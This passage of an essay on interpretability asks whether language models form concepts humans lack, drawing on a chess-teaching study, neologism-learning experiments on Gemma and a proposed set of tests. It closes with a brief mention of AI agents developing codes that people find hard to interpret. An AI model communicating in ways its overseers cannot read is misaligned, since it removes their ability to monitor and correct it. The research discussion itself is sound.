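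Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what this puzzle shares with another one for the same concept. Even so, the grandmaster's score for the concept rose from zero to two out of four. If that gain was real, people can start to use a concept before anyone can define it. A poor description is therefore weak evidence that a concept belongs in X.

### New words for a model's concepts

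Hard-to-describe concepts might be easier to discuss if they had names. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added invented words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model. They started each new word with a copy of an unrelated word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents a word in the model), then trained only that copy. Each training example contained a question, a request for the kind of answer the new word named, and an answer with the intended quality.

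They measured how much of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training answers the new word closed:

(score with the word − usual score) / (score of the training answers − usual score)

For example, the model's answers usually averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for a new word meaning "single-sentence" averaged 1.2. The word closed 98% of this gap, which corresponds to an average of about two sentences. Across seven simple concepts, including flattery and wrong answers, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap.

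Hewitt and colleagues chose these concepts themselves, so the experiment shows how to give a model a word for something people already understand. It doesn't reveal any unknown concepts. But because we know what each word should mean, the experiment is a good test of the labels a model produces.

When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the single-sentence word, one of its odder suggestions was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" then cut Gemma's answers to 15.8 sentences on average. It also cut the median answer of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. The concept it expresses here is brevity, which humans already have, though someone who saw the effect without knowing its history might suspect an alien concept.

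Another new word made Gemma say "like" more often, and it closed 103% of the gap. Its synonyms included "solitary" and "lone", probably because the researchers had started it from the numbers for "single". A longer description, which another model wrote from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire about the word, closed only 32% of the gap. The word comes close to meeting all three of Pierucci and colleagues' criteria, because it works reliably on new questions, has a strong effect and gets poor descriptions. But anyone can understand that its effect is to make Gemma say "like" a lot.

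In a further experiment, an answer counted as "likely" if a Gemini model gave it a clearly higher average probability than a reference answer. With a new word for this concept, Gemma produced likely answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when it saw five examples in the prompt instead. People would probably struggle to recognise these answers by reading them, but they do understand the concept of probability and can define "likely" in this way.

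### Missing, unnamed or badly isolated

Having no word for something is different from having no concept of it. Pierucci and colleagues give the example of Russian, which has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue. English speakers call both "blue", but they can see the difference and learn the Russian words.

The table shows how researchers might distinguish between a feature they have isolated badly, a concept people have but have not yet named, and a concept people do not have.

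| Test | Badly isolated | Not yet named | Lacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other methods find the same feature | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Changing its parts separately has the same total effect | Yes | No | No |
| Another network learns it from examples | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| People learn it from the same examples | Perhaps | Yes | No |

The first row is inconclusive because sparse autoencoders with the same penalty might all merge the same two features. The second row is more useful for the mixture of contracts and French. If steering towards contracts and steering towards French together account for everything the mixture does, we don't need to suppose that the model has a third concept. Success in the last two rows doesn't prove that the feature is a single concept, because both people and networks might learn "contracts or French" as an odd but usable category.

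The "no" in the last row is the hardest result to establish, because people may fail to learn something for many reasons. The chess study had only about four puzzles per concept before the lesson and four after. Suppose the grandmasters learned every concept, and this raised their chance of solving a puzzle from 25% to 50%. With so few puzzles, about a third of the concepts, or four or five of the 13, would still show no gain. The study found no gain for five, so it gives no reason to think any of the concepts were impossible to learn.

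More puzzles would help, but people can also fail for reasons other than lacking a concept. Almost nobody could sort pages at a glance by whether they contain an even number of *e*s, though everyone understands the rule and could apply it by counting. Participants should therefore have time, paper and a computer, and be able to test their guesses on new examples.

Researchers would also have to decide what counts as success. Pierucci and colleagues define H by whether people can "adequately" relate a representation to their concepts, but they don't say how close the match has to be. If people learned to predict a feature correctly 80% of the time and another network was correct 95% of the time, it would be unclear whether the feature belonged in H.

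The test would be fairer if researchers taught people both the candidate and a known human concept that takes another network about as many examples to learn as the candidate. If people repeatedly learned the human concept but not the candidate, even with different teaching methods, that would be some evidence that the candidate is hard for humans in particular, though it wouldn't show that nobody could ever learn it.

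Pierucci and colleagues suggest that concepts humans lack may be more likely to develop among AI agents trained together, because the agents' representations would adapt more to what is useful to other agents and less to human language. They cite work in which agents completed a shared task almost perfectly using codes that people found hard to interpret. But a code for familiar things can also be hard to interpret, so any candidate concept from these agents would need the same tests.
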